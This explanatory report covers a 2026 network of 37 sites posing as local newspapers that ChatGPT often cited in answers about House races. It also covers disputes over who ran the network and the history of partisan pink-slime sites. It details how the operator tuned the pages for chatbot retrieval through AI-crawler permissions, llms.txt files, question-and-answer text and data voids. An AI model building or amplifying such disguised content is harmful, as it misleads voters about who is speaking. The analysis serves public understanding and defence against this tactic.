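# Reactions to the 2026 network of imitation news sites cited by ChatGPT, and the U.S. rules on political advertising disclosure

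## What did NPR find about ChatGPT and the 37 websites?

In the weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, a security firm and then several news outlets described websites that looked like small local newspapers, with names such as the Kalamazoo Beacon and the Wolverine State Report. Most of what they published promoted Democratic candidates. The security firm, VisionHeight of Israel, grouped 37 of the sites together in a report of 14 October, and those 37 make up the network. On 30 October the American public broadcaster NPR reported that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, often cited the network in answers about close House races.

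An imitation local news site borrows a local newspaper's name and look to promote a political side. Researchers often call such sites "pink slime", after a cheap filler in ground beef. Two disputes followed NPR's story. One is about who ran the sites, since at least one conservative outlet blamed Democrats before anyone had identified an operator. The other is about American campaign finance law, which requires some political messages to carry a notice of who paid for them. It is far from obvious that this requirement covers an unpaid web page or a chatbot's summary of one.

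Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), published a day after NPR's report, describes NPR's findings in detail. It repeats NPR's figures without the full list of questions or the full answers, so it is a better source for the totals than for any closer analysis of them. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026), published in the trade outlet CyberScoop two weeks before NPR's report, separately supports some of NPR's other findings. Johnson interviewed Nitsan Daniel, VisionHeight's co-founder and chief technology officer.

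### How a chatbot finds a page and cites it

The language model behind a chatbot learns from text collected up to a certain date. That text cannot cover websites that appeared later, so the chatbot searches the web to answer current questions. The software turns the user's question into one or more search queries and sends them to an index, a ranked store of pages collected by automated programs called crawlers. The index returns a list of pages, and the software gives the model text from some of them along with the question. The model then writes a summary with links to some of the pages.

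To influence the answer, a page must therefore be accessible to crawlers, rank well in the index for the query, and contain text that is easy to lift into an answer. Writing and structuring pages to meet these conditions is called answer engine optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation. Johnson's claim that such content can "essentially train the AI" to retrieve it is loosely worded. Training changes the model itself, and its effects can outlast the page, whereas search brings in a page when the model answers and stops doing so once the page drops out of the index. The citations NPR counted are evidence of search. The sites were also only five weeks old when NPR ran its test, which left little time for their text to enter training data.

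A citation is weaker evidence than it looks, for both readers and researchers. It means that the software retrieved a page and presented it as support. It doesn't mean that anyone has checked the page, and when an answer has several links, it can be hard to tell which one a given phrase came from.

All of this is easier when little has been written about a topic, a gap that researchers call a data void. Thousands of pages explain a presidential candidate's tax policy, but only two or three may cover a city council candidate's views on housing. A new page about those views that repeats a voter's question almost word for word has little competition.

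### The Kalamazoo Beacon

In its leading example, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in southwest Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. According to Bot Mutiny, the chatbot placed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon.

The Beacon says it covers Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan and the lakeshore communities, but NPR found 16 stories on the site, all about McCann's policy positions and record as a state legislator. Smith (2026), in *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, gives the same account on the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection and adds that the Beacon was one of several sources for the answer. The operator had also labelled the stories as news articles in the site's source code, where visitors would not normally see the label but search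 engines could read it and use it to sort the page.

ChatGPT's phrase may even have been accurate. If a site exists to publish one candidate's positions at length, that candidate will quite likely have the most detailed published plan, and a model that compares the text it has retrieved will describe the plan that way. The voter asked who cares about affordability, but the answer, shown with a newspaper's name beside it, was closer to a measure of who had the most text online.

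After OpenAI replied to NPR's questions, NPR returned to the example and ran a query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon in all five answers, but only some of them still described McCann's plan as the most detailed.

NPR noted that most of the sites are openly partisan and link to material such as congressional voting records. Bot Mutiny does not report that NPR found any false statements about the candidates in the articles. The false impression came from the sites' names, self-descriptions and hidden labels, and from the missing information about who was paying.

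### What the network consisted of

The Beacon was one of ten news-style sites in the network that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race. Each of those ten candidates also had a second site with opinion articles urging people to vote for them. If the opinion sites are all among the 37, as the account implies, these pairs account for 20 of them. The other sites promoted other candidates, mostly Democrats, for federal, state and local offices, including some nonpartisan posts such as judgeships.

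According to Johnson, each targeted state usually had five or six sites, some presenting themselves as hard news and others as opinion, under names like the Peach State Bulletin in Georgia. The sites cited one another, so a person who followed the links would have kept landing on the same few apparently independent local outlets, all in agreement. The links might also have raised the sites' search rankings, since search engines have long treated links from other sites as a sign of worth, but nobody has shown that they did.

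CyberScoop found statements of the form "Candidate X is the stronger choice" repeated hundreds of times, with small changes for voters who care about housing, taxes or other issues. The writing was not much like journalism, and few people would read it through, but it gives a search system a separate ready-made answer to each question a voter might type.

VisionHeight's published report covered 37 websites in six states. A day later, Daniel told CyberScoop that the firm had found at least 460 pages in at least 14 states, including Arizona, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Virginia. Some pages targeted House races in at least seven of the states, and others targeted contests for secretary of state, statewide judicial seats and local office. The larger count rests on Daniel's statement in the interview. NPR's story and the technical evidence described next concern only the 37 websites.

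### Signs of a single operator

VisionHeight collected dated records for the network, namely the sites' name registrations and the digital certificates that let browsers connect to them securely. Andreas Sjöstedt, co-founder of the forensics firm Erebus, collected the same kinds of records but had no part in VisionHeight's research. According to Bot Mutiny, which relays NPR's account, all 37 sites were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes.

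That is 36 names, registered an average of about 13 seconds apart. Separate campaigns in six states, each deciding on its own to launch a local paper, would not produce this pattern. It is about as strong a sign of a single registrant as public records can offer, but much weaker evidence of who that registrant was. A party committee, a contractor working for several clients, a wealthy individual, or a person testing a product could have registered the names in one sitting. The records also cannot show whether the candidates knew.

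VisionHeight suspected that the operator had used AI to write some of the articles because they appeared in large batches during September and October. The repetitive text makes this plausible, but the firm was guessing from volume, and an ordinary script filling in templates could have produced much of the same material.

### Features aimed at AI systems

NPR and VisionHeight both concluded that the operator built the sites with chatbots in mind. Three features support this conclusion, some more strongly than others.

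Websites can publish a file that tells crawlers whether they may visit, and many news publishers now use it to keep AI companies out. The network's sites used it to explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers. This probably made little technical difference, because well-behaved crawlers treat a site with no instructions as open. But naming the AI crawlers one by one is decent evidence that the sites were meant for AI systems to read.

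Many articles also used a question-and-answer format, which probably mattered more in practice. When a paragraph opens with the voter's question and then answers it, a search system can easily match it and a model can easily summarise it.

Every site in the network had an llms.txt file, a plain-text file that lists a website's content for AI systems to read. Alisha Ukani, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites do not have one. Surveys of technical companies are consistent with this, though the file is not rare among these companies. In June 2026, the trade publication webhosting.today (2026) found it on 110 of the 589 web-hosting companies' sites that gave a definite answer. On 1 November, the directory APIs.io checked the sites of companies that offer programming interfaces and reported in *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt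 as security.txt* (2026) that 7,588 of the 26,886 that answered, or about 28 percent, had the file. Such companies adopt new web conventions much more readily than a small-town newspaper would, so both shares are probably well above the average for the web.

An llms.txt file is weak evidence of intent on its own, since common website plug-ins can generate it. webhosting.today traced 28 of its 110 files to plug-ins, and one widely used plug-in creates the file by default. The file's effect is even more doubtful. Jeremy Howard of the research company Answer.AI proposed the format in September 2024. In June 2025 John Mueller of Google wrote that no AI system was using it, and an analysis of server logs by the search-marketing company Ahrefs found that AI crawlers barely requested it. webhosting.today's article counters that an AI agent may fetch the file only when a user asks about that particular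 site, which would leave fewer requests in the logs. Even so, the files are better evidence of what the operator hoped for than of why ChatGPT cited the Beacon. Finding out why would take an experiment comparing matched sites with and without each feature, and no such experiment on this network has come to light.

Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR she thought it made sense for campaigns and their allies to optimise their message for chatbots, but that the operator had crossed into deception by posing as a news outlet. A candidate's own website could have question-and-answer pages, open crawler permissions and an llms.txt file without misleading anyone about who was speaking.

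### The test of 22 and 23 October

NPR wrote 37 questions and put them to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and Google's search engine over two days. (The match with the number of websites appears to be a coincidence.) ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 of its answers, or 51 percent. Seventeen of those answers linked to a site posing as a local outlet, and the other two linked to one of the network's state-level sites.

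NPR also reported that ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report every time for five Michigan city council candidates the site had covered. This seems inconsistent with the main count, which includes only two state-level citations. Perhaps NPR asked about the council candidates separately or classed the site as local, but Bot Mutiny does not explain the difference. Either way, one would expect this result for the candidates who get the least news coverage.

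Gemini cited none of the network's pages and declined to answer in seven instances. The sites did not appear on Google's first page of search results or in the AI summary above them. However, VisionHeight had found at least one of the sites on Google's first page in early October, ranked above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, and Google told NPR that it had since acted against a policy violation in that instance. NPR may therefore have tested Google after a clean-up, so its findings do not prove that Google's systems were immune. Daniel told Johnson that the AI search service Perplexity had also cited the network, giving a page from another of its sites, the Tarheel State Report, as the first source for an answer.

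The figure of 19 out of 37 is uncertain because NPR asked each question only once, and NPR itself warned that a chatbot can answer the same question quite differently the next time. This is a serious weakness for any single question but a milder one for the total, because chance variations partly cancel. If each question has its own fixed probability of drawing a citation, and the answers are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the total is at most the square root of 37 × ¼, or about 3. The long-run average for these questions would then probably lie between 13 and 25 citations per round, which is a wide range but well above zero.

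Change over time is harder to allow for, because NPR's numbers describe two days in October, while a search index changes daily and companies adjust their products without notice. The Washington Post ran a similar test on a separate election website, the Ballot Brief. According to the results quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), Anthropic's chatbot Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the newspaper's second round of tests it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief.

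The choice of questions matters more than either. NPR wrote them knowing about the network, and its question about affordability in Michigan's 4th district is the sort that the sites existed to answer. A voter who asked how to register or which candidate led the polls would have been less likely to see the Beacon cited. The "about half the time" rate therefore applies to NPR's questions and can't be generalized to everything people ask ChatGPT about House races, still less to election questions in general.

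Nobody has measured how many voters saw an answer that drew on the network. Werdmuller cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that found 42 percent of American adults use AI to ask questions, which suggests a large possible audience. Nobody knows how many of those people lived in the ten districts, asked a chatbot to compare the candidates, and received one of these links, and OpenAI is probably the only organisation with the records to work it out. Citation counts also don't show whether such an answer changed anybody's vote.

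### Denials and silence

NPR could not find or reach the operators, but it asked several of those who stood to benefit. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona Democrat whom the network promoted, denied being behind the websites and said she did not know who was. In a phone call, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for House races, also denied involvement. McCann did not respond, nor did the Democratic super PACs American Bridge 21st Century, Tomorrow Together and House Majority PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not give the money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

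This evidence is inconclusive. The denials from one candidate and one committee rule out, at best, only those two. People with nothing to hide often leave press inquiries unanswered in the last days of a campaign. The names on the list also reflect where NPR thought to look, and no published evidence ties any of them to the registrations of 15 September.

VisionHeight did not identify the network's operator either. Daniel told Johnson that the operator's identity mattered less than how easily others, foreign or domestic, could copy the method. On 31 October, Strom (2026) blamed Democrats in the headline of an article on the conservative site Hot Air, *NPR Reveals Democrat Scheme to Rig AIs Into Deceiving Voters*. A day later, Smith, writing for a similar readership, reported that the people running the network remained unidentified.

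## How did conservative outlets present the findings, and does the evidence support them?

Strom and Smith worked from the same NPR report and published a day apart, but they made different claims. Strom's claim was about who ran the network, while Smith's was about what ChatGPT had cited and which party stood to gain. Smith's claim would hold no matter who ran the network.

### Hot Air and Legal Insurrection

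Hot Air, which belongs to the conservative publisher Townhall Media, posted Strom's article on 31 October, three days before the election. The site announced in the headline that NPR had revealed a "Democrat Scheme to Rig AIs". It was just as definite in the one-line description for search engines and social networks, calling the network a "Democrat-backed AI misinformation campaign". The article's keywords include "Big Tech", "voter deception" and "dark money", the usual American term for election spending by groups that keep their donors secret. These keywords connect a story about 37 anonymous websites to a much larger complaint about misinformation and the institutions that spread it. The blog ZeroHedge republished the article.

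NPR had in fact reported that it could not find out who ran the sites. People who share a link often pass on only the headline and description, and anyone who saw just those would have believed that NPR had traced the network to Democrats. The headline is misleading even if Strom's guess about the operator proves right.

Naming NPR probably also made the charge more persuasive. Conservatives have long accused the broadcaster of favouring the left, so a finding from NPR that embarrasses Democrats can look like an admission. Smith remarked that the investigation had come from NPR "of all outlets".

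Smith also mocked the websites, joking that the Kalamazoo Beacon "apparently has a rather narrow definition of local news". But in its headline, Legal Insurrection said only that the sites were "Boosting Democrats", which describes an effect. Directly below, it told readers that nobody knew who ran the network, and Smith repeated this in the opening paragraph.

The phrase "Fake News Sites" in Smith's headline is less precise than the rest because it can mean either sites that only pretend to be news outlets or sites that publish false stories. Only the first meaning is well supported.

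### Reactions elsewhere

Other coverage was more reserved about blame. Bot Mutiny's headline named the candidates the sites promoted but not the operator. The press had also covered the general worry before NPR's story. The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), which lists other outlets' stories, listed one on 28 September, 13 days after the network's registration. SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) said the story was about "partisan websites" posing as independent local outlets and shaping chatbots' answers on key races. The summary named neither a party nor a website, so the story may have been about different sites.

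The researchers NPR consulted focused more on the method than on the party. DiResta, who had called the imitation of news outlets deceptive, said that disclosing the funding "would be obviously the ethical thing to do here", and that the operator should at least have indicated that the sites were linked. A notice on each page saying that the same people ran all 37 sites would have named nobody, but it would have kept readers from thinking that several local papers had independently reached the same view. Patrick Warren of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub told NPR "There's nothing new under the sun", noting that disguised advertising has a long history.

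OpenAI and Google treated the matter as a question of search quality. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements", and that the company acts to improve responses when it learns of problems. That defence is hard to apply here, because readers need to know roughly what a source is to judge it, and the operator had disguised what these sites were. Google spokesperson Davis Thompson said that the company's AI features rely on search rankings designed to "block spam and abuse".

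Apart from the denials by Mendoza and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, no public comment has come to light from the promoted candidates or from Bill Huizenga, the Republican who held the Michigan seat that McCann was contesting. This is a little surprising, since a candidate whose opponent is getting help from an imitation newspaper has an obvious reason to complain. But NPR's story appeared only four days before the vote, and a complaint would have drawn more attention to the Beacon. No notable response from commentators on the left has surfaced either.

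### Testing the "scheme" claim

"Democrat scheme" most naturally means that the Democratic Party, or someone acting for it, built the network to influence what chatbots tell voters. For that to be true, the sites must share an operator, favour Democrats and have been aimed at chatbots, and the operator must be the party or its agent.

The evidence for a shared operator is strong, although VisionHeight has a commercial interest in such discoveries. Its website advertises software that links internet addresses, domain names and security certificates to map "complete campaigns from origin", and finding a network shortly before an election is good publicity for that product. Sjöstedt's part is important because it means the registration dates and times do not depend on VisionHeight's word alone.

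Tools can show that websites are connected without identifying the person who runs them. VisionHeight's site lists a case study by Daniel that promises "operator-level intelligence" on a Chinese espionage campaign against telecommunications companies. A firm that advertises such work would presumably have named the operator of the 37 websites if its data had allowed it.

There is little dispute that the sites favoured Democrats. All ten of the single-candidate news sites promoted Democrats, though nobody has published a full breakdown of the candidates by party, and some of the offices were nonpartisan. A publisher choosing a side in each race by coin toss would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking ten Democrats.

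There is also good evidence that the operator wanted to reach chatbots, but "rig" is too strong a word. Nobody has reported that the operator broke into OpenAI's systems or hid instructions to the model in the pages (prompt injection). The operator published text that suited the search software, and the software picked it up. "Gamed" would be fairer, particularly as Google found that one of the sites had broken its rules.

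No direct evidence shows that the operator was the party or acted for it, and the better-supported parts of the claim do surprisingly little to fill the gap. Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only if one of them makes the evidence more likely than the other does. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence under the first explanation ÷ its probability under the second)

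A party committee and an unconnected Democratic enthusiast would be about equally likely to build websites that praise Democrats, so the praise barely changes the odds between them. The shared registration and the features aimed at AI systems don't help much either, since both could register domain names in a batch and copy current advice on attracting chatbots. These facts are strong evidence against a politically neutral operator, but they don't show which of the many people who wanted Democrats to win was responsible.

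"Democrat scheme" could simply mean a scheme by somebody who favours Democrats, and the evidence comes close to supporting that reading. But "Democrat-backed" implies that Democrats were supporting someone else's operation, and "dark money" implies a funder. No published evidence supports either implication.

### Who could have run the sites?

The range of offices is probably the most useful clue in the published accounts. A single House campaign would have had little reason to pay for websites promoting nine other candidates. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which exists to win House seats, would have been an odd buyer of articles about judges and Michigan city council candidates, as would a super PAC devoted to House races. The clue isn't decisive, because around 20 of the 37 sites apparently concerned House races, but it fits better with a group interested in every level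 of government, or with somebody who wasn't spending a committee's money.

A consultant with several clients would explain both the mix of offices and the registration in one batch. Political consultants were paying attention to AI search by then. Gehrke's *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* describes an audit of the Texas campaigns by the firm GPS Impact. Gehrke writes that AI answers now appear above the ordinary links and advertisements, and that Google's AI summary often fills the first screen on mobile phones, where roughly 70 percent of election-related searches take place. Retailers such as Walmart and Home Depot had begun to adapt, according to Gehrke, while political campaigns were only starting to.

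A consultant who accepted that analysis would have had a service to sell. However, auditing search results is very different from inventing newspapers, and nothing connects GPS Impact to the network. Even if a consultant was responsible, that would not show what the candidates knew. They may have approved the websites, bought vaguely described help with "AI visibility" without asking how it worked, or never heard of the consultant.

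The network might instead have been a marketing test, built to show future customers that the method worked. This would help explain the interest in city council candidates, since a demonstration is most likely to succeed where there is little competing material. The choice of Democrats is also consistent with this explanation. A test would work equally well with Republicans, but many American political consultancies work for only one party, and such a firm would naturally use candidates its customers liked.

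A lone supporter could probably have built the whole network, despite its 37 sites, for a few thousand dollars at most. An ordinary domain name costs about $12 a year, so 37 of them would cost roughly $450. Hosting small, text-heavy sites is also cheap, and an AI model can write the articles.

Publishers no longer need a newsroom to fill a local-looking website. *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) describes another Michigan example, Prism News, a network that uses AI to rewrite local reporting in the north of the state. Critics there worry about accuracy and trust, but Prism News does publish local stories, including one about a chicken farm. The Beacon's 16 articles about one candidate would be unlikely to attract a general readership, so the network is probably not an ordinary news business.

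The remaining possibility is a hostile actor, either a foreign operation or a domestic opponent hoping to discredit Democrats. Foreign involvement has a precedent. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on dozens of imitation local news sites owned by John Mark Dougan, a former US marine who had fled to Russia while facing criminal charges in Florida. Those sites had spread a false claim that the Democratic Party was behind the attempt to kill Donald Trump that July. Before the 2026 vote, the PBS News article *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (Landers, 2026) also reported a warning about newly created election sites.

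The network's content doesn't look much like Dougan's. It promoted candidates for minor offices and linked to congressional voting records, whereas Dougan's sites had circulated an inflammatory made-up story. A foreign operator could have been building a respectable record for later use, but there is no sign of this. Framing the Democrats this way seems a poor plan for a Republican, who would have had to give ten of them free publicity in close races and then hope that somebody exposed the websites before election day.

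The available clues therefore make some operators more plausible than others without singling one out. Better evidence could do so, and it would differ from one possibility to the next:

| Possible operator | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | Articles that reuse unpublished campaign material, or a campaign payment for the sites |
| A party committee or super PAC | A payment to whoever controlled the domain accounts |
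| A consultant | Invoices, or a hosting account shared with the firm's other clients |
| A lone supporter | A personal account that paid the bills, with no sign of reimbursement |
| A marketing test | A sales presentation that uses the network's results |
| A hostile actor | Servers or accounts shared with earlier influence operations |

Most of this evidence is private. Since 2018, public registration records have usually shown the registration date and the company that handled it, but not the customer's name. Researchers could therefore date the registrations precisely without knowing who had made them. The company that sold the domain names probably holds billing details, which a reporter can request but only an investigator with legal authority can demand. Even those details might not identify the real client if the buyer used a false name or a contractor opened the account.

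### The case for blaming Democrats

The best argument for Strom's framing is that Democratic operatives have built imitation local news sites before. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) tied a network of at least 51 such sites to prominent Democratic operatives. More recently, *Soros-Funded Fake News Site Falsely Identified Abdul El-Sayed as 'Veteran' in Mailer* (Anderson and Goodman, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, described a newspaper-style mailing in Michigan itself, sent by the Michigan Independent. Its parent organisation, the American Independent, was founded by the Democratic operative David Brock. Given these cases, it is reasonable to suspect that similar people are behind another set of pro-Democratic local papers.

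They also had a motive. In *The Next Information War Is Already Here*, Robinson, a left-leaning strategist, complains that the right runs a nonstop information machine that includes "fake local news sites," and describes AI search as an additional threat. Someone who believed this could easily conclude that Democrats needed to compete for influence over chatbots' answers. The essay shows that the idea was circulating on the left, but it is not evidence about the network.

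Suspicion is understandable because the network benefited Democrats and covered six states, and some organisations did not answer NPR. The possible operators are not all equally likely.

Past cases are a biased guide, however, because a network can be attributed only if its operators left traces. In 2022, the conservative outlet TheBlaze ran a headline much like Strom's, *Democratic operatives create more than 50 partisan websites disguised as 'local news'*, but it could point to Local Report Inc., a business registered in Florida that Axios had already named. The Michigan Independent put its own name on its mailing. Companies and established organisations leave traces like these, but an individual with a credit card mostly doesn't, so the known cases probably under-represent such people and make professional operatives look more dominant than they are. Readers of TheBlaze's article could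 also look up the company and check the claim, while Strom had no comparable evidence to offer.

"Operatives" and "the party" also mean different things. Consultants, former campaign staff and independent groups can work for a Democratic victory without instructions from a party committee. If one of them turned out to run the network, "a scheme by Democratic operatives" would be accurate, but the party's responsibility would still depend on who had asked for the work, paid for it or known about it.

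McCann and the three super PACs did not reply to NPR. If the network had a single operator and was not a joint venture, at most one of the four ran it, and at least three were silent for some other reason. Silence was evidently common among people who had not built the websites, so it is very weak evidence that any one of them did.

The denials deserve somewhat more weight, at least for those who made them, as a comparison with 2024 shows. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats using Google search ads to falsify news headlines* concerned advertisements that attached campaign-written headlines to links to news articles. The Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, told the newspaper that the allegation of manipulated headlines was "completely false", but defended the message, saying "we are making sure voters know about it". It was disputing how its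 conduct was described. In 2026 the House committee denied any involvement, a more categorical claim that a single invoice or email could disprove.

The most common reply to claims like Strom's is that nobody has produced financial records showing that the party paid. That is a good reason not to assert that it did, but it doesn't rule out payment. Large networks are easier to trace through their finances. Columbia Journalism Review's *The non profits and PACs that spent 14 million* covers spending in 2021 and 2022 on a network called Metric Media, which researchers traced through financial disclosures. The 37 websites may have cost less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. A committee's reports normally name the consultant it paid without listing everything the consultant bought, so a monthly fee could cover a few hundred dollars' worth of domain names without the reports mentioning them.

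No one is known to have publicly identified the operator since the election on 3 November. Some relevant filings do not exist yet. Nonprofits that are not registered as political committees disclose much of their spending in annual tax returns, and most returns covering autumn 2026 are not due until 2027.

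## Is the tactic new, and do both parties use it?

Imitation local news is older than ChatGPT, and supporters of both parties have paid for it. The Republicans' House campaign committee ran a set of such sites in 2014, conservative donors have since helped fund a network of more than a thousand, and Democratic-aligned groups have run several others since at least 2018. By 2026, the way the articles reached voters had changed. Earlier operators generally had to pay for an audience or reach one through political allies, while the operator of the 37 websites could rely on a chatbot to deliver the articles.

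### Earlier imitation news networks

In 2014 the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the party's campaign arm for House races, set up 20 websites that looked like news sites and attacked Democratic candidates. Michigan Public's *What's news, what's fake news, and do all voters know the difference?* describes one of them, the South Michigan Update, which consisted of a single article attacking the Democrat Pamela Byrnes and a video ad for her Republican opponent, Tim Walberg. National Journal reported that year that the committee was using Google search ads to attract local readers.

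The committee identified itself as the payer in a box at the very bottom of the page. Mike Cavender, who ran an association of broadcast journalists, called the format unethical and thought many visitors would miss the box. The committee's spokesman, Daniel Scarpinato, replied that these were "real political attack websites" and that voters could tell. Walberg's campaign said the congressman had not seen or approved the site. If that is true, even a party committee can build a website to help a candidate without the candidate's knowledge.

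The conservative network Metric Media worked on a much larger scale. Its founders launched more than a thousand local sites before the 2020 election, and the total reached nearly 1,300. They filled the sites with press releases and software-generated stories based on public data, and mixed in political advocacy. The automation sometimes produced errors, such as a South Carolina site's report that Democratic support in one county "rises -3%".

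Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center traced some of the network's funding. According to their 2024 article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million*, four political action committees (PACs) and four nonprofits paid companies in the network more than $14 million in 2021 and 2022. Nearly $5 million came from the network's own foundation. Most of the remaining $9 million or so came from three groups backed by the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein. The payments also covered robocalls, text messages, research and consulting, so the cost of the news sites themselves is unknown.

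CJR's *'Pink slime' network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* (2022) describes printed newspapers from the network that arrived at homes in Arizona, Kansas and Illinois before that year's elections. A PAC funded largely by the investor Peter Thiel paid for pages in the Arizona paper, the Grand Canyon Times, which promoted the PAC's Senate candidate, Blake Masters. The Arizona and Kansas papers carried disclaimers, but the Illinois papers had only a publisher's note promising "quality local content". The network also ran Facebook advertisements. Masters lost, as did candidates for governor whom the network had promoted in Illinois and Texas, but three defeats are poor evidence of whether the coverage changed any votes.

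CJR's *One super-PAC's curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi–news site* (2024) describes two Democratic-aligned efforts that relied on Facebook. In 2018 the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret, sponsored pages for five supposed local outlets in three states, with names such as the Colorado Chronicle and Verified Virginia. The outlets looked independent of one another but ran nearly identical ads.

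The Main Street Sentinel, which appeared in Michigan in February 2022 and lasted about a year, had far more money. Its backers spent about $1.4 million on Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The first advertisements praised Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, attacked the state's Republicans and credited President Biden with a strong economy. The advertisements appeared on screens at least 108 million times, almost always in Michigan, which is more than ten times for every resident of the state. They carried the notice "Paid for by The Main Street Sentinel", but NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, could not find that name in any state's business register.

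Campaign mailers then cited the Sentinel's articles. Forward Majority Action, a group that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures, published 92 mailers for Michigan voters comparing the candidates in their districts. Thirty-eight of them cited the Sentinel, 69 times in all, and always for claims about a Democrat. In one district, all five mailers relied on it for every claim about the Democrat's positions. The citations made the mailers look as if they were based on research into local news. The web addresses of cited stories used the same district codes as the mailers' file names, but CJR did not establish that the group had any connection to the site, and the group did not respond to CJR's questions.

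The 51 Democratic-aligned sites that Axios reported on in 2022 did not use digital advertising. According to Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy*, they mixed items about local sports and attractions with slanted political stories, which friendly politicians and groups shared. The Democratic parties of Georgia and Michigan and the party's Senate campaign committee used the stories in their communications. Stacey Abrams, then running for governor of Georgia, promoted one story but later deleted the post and linked to the newspaper reporter whose work the site had allegedly copied.

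Axios also reported that the American Independent, whose writers supplied many of the stories, got part of its money from the nonprofit arm of American Bridge, a super PAC that was one of the groups that did not answer NPR in October 2026. The old link is a fair reason to question American Bridge, but it is not evidence that the group had anything to do with the registrations of 15 September. The 51 sites named a publishing company and showed their writers' bylines, whereas NPR could find no one responsible for the newer network.

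| Operation | Political side | Known size | Main routes to readers | Whom readers could identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRCC sites, 2014 | Republican | 20 sites | Search advertisements | The committee, at the foot of the page |
| Sixteen Thirty Fund outlets, 2018 | Democratic-aligned | 5 outlets | Facebook | Invented outlet names |
| Metric Media | Conservative | Nearly 1,300 sites, over $14 million in 2021–22 | Websites, printed papers, Facebook | The publisher, but often not the funders |
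| Local Report, 2021–22 | Democratic-aligned | At least 51 sites | Messages from political allies | A company and its writers |
| Main Street Sentinel, 2022 | Democratic-aligned | 1 site, about $1.4 million in advertisements | Facebook, citations in mailers | A publisher with undisclosed backers |
| The 2026 network | Mostly promoted Democrats | 37 sites | Chatbots and search | No operator that NPR could find |

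These cases show that both sides use the tactic, but not which side uses it more. Metric Media is the largest network here by number of sites, yet the Sentinel reached a very large audience with just one. Researchers are also more likely to find operations that advertise or file financial reports than those that do neither. Carnegie Mellon University's *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (2026) reports that partisan operations spent millions of dollars promoting such sites on social media before key elections.

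Only the 2014 sites came directly from a national party committee, and they disclosed most openly who had paid for them. The others belonged to donors, nonprofits and companies associated with the parties.

### What changes when a chatbot is the first reader

Chatbots were citing imitation local news before NPR tested the network. NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots in Politico Magazine on 25 September, ten days after the network was registered. This was evidently the article that SEJ listed three days later. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. NewsGuard's analysts wrote questions about candidates and issues that 12 imitation news sites, six leaning left and six leaning right, had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2 percent of 168 answers.

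ChatGPT did so most often, at 70.8 percent, and xAI's Grok least often, at 29.2 percent. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, these are 17 and 7 answers out of 24, so the gap between the two is large, but small differences in the ranking mean little. The researchers, like NPR, chose questions that suited the sites, so the rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard sells labels for judging news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

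The audit's 12 sites probably included none of the network's 37, which had only just appeared, yet ChatGPT cited the 12 at least as readily as it cited the network in NPR's test. The questions differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, an imitation newspaper evidently doesn't need to belong to this network, with its long lists of permitted AI crawlers, to be cited by a chatbot.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard's analysts thought the gap might have more to do with how often the left-leaning sites posted than with political bias in the chatbots. If they are right, either party could get its sites into more answers by publishing more.

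The biggest practical change is that an operator no longer has to pay for each view. The Sentinel needed a seven-figure advertising budget, and printed newspapers need postage. Chatbot citations are free, so an operator with a few hundred dollars can at least compete for them.

Advertising and mail also leave records. CJR used Meta's public advertising library to estimate the Sentinel's spending and audience, and the Kansas newspaper carried the return address of the advocacy group CatholicVote. There is no comparable public archive of chatbot answers. NPR and NewsGuard had to make up their own questions and check the answers, so neither could measure how many voters had seen the sites.

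An operator can also succeed with a less convincing imitation of a newspaper. Metric Media and Local Report surrounded their political stories with local filler, which made the sites look like newspapers to anyone browsing them. The Kalamazoo Beacon published its 16 stories about Sean McCann without such filler. But search software retrieves individual pages, so a page that answers the user's question may be retrieved even if the site has none of a newspaper's other content.

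Disclaimers are also less dependable when readers get the information from a chatbot. Anyone who scrolled to the bottom of the South Michigan Update could find out who had paid for it, but a chatbot may receive only the passage that matches the user's question, or may leave the notice out of its summary. In NewsGuard's audit, about 81 answers cited one of the sites, but only one answer mentioned that a source was partisan.

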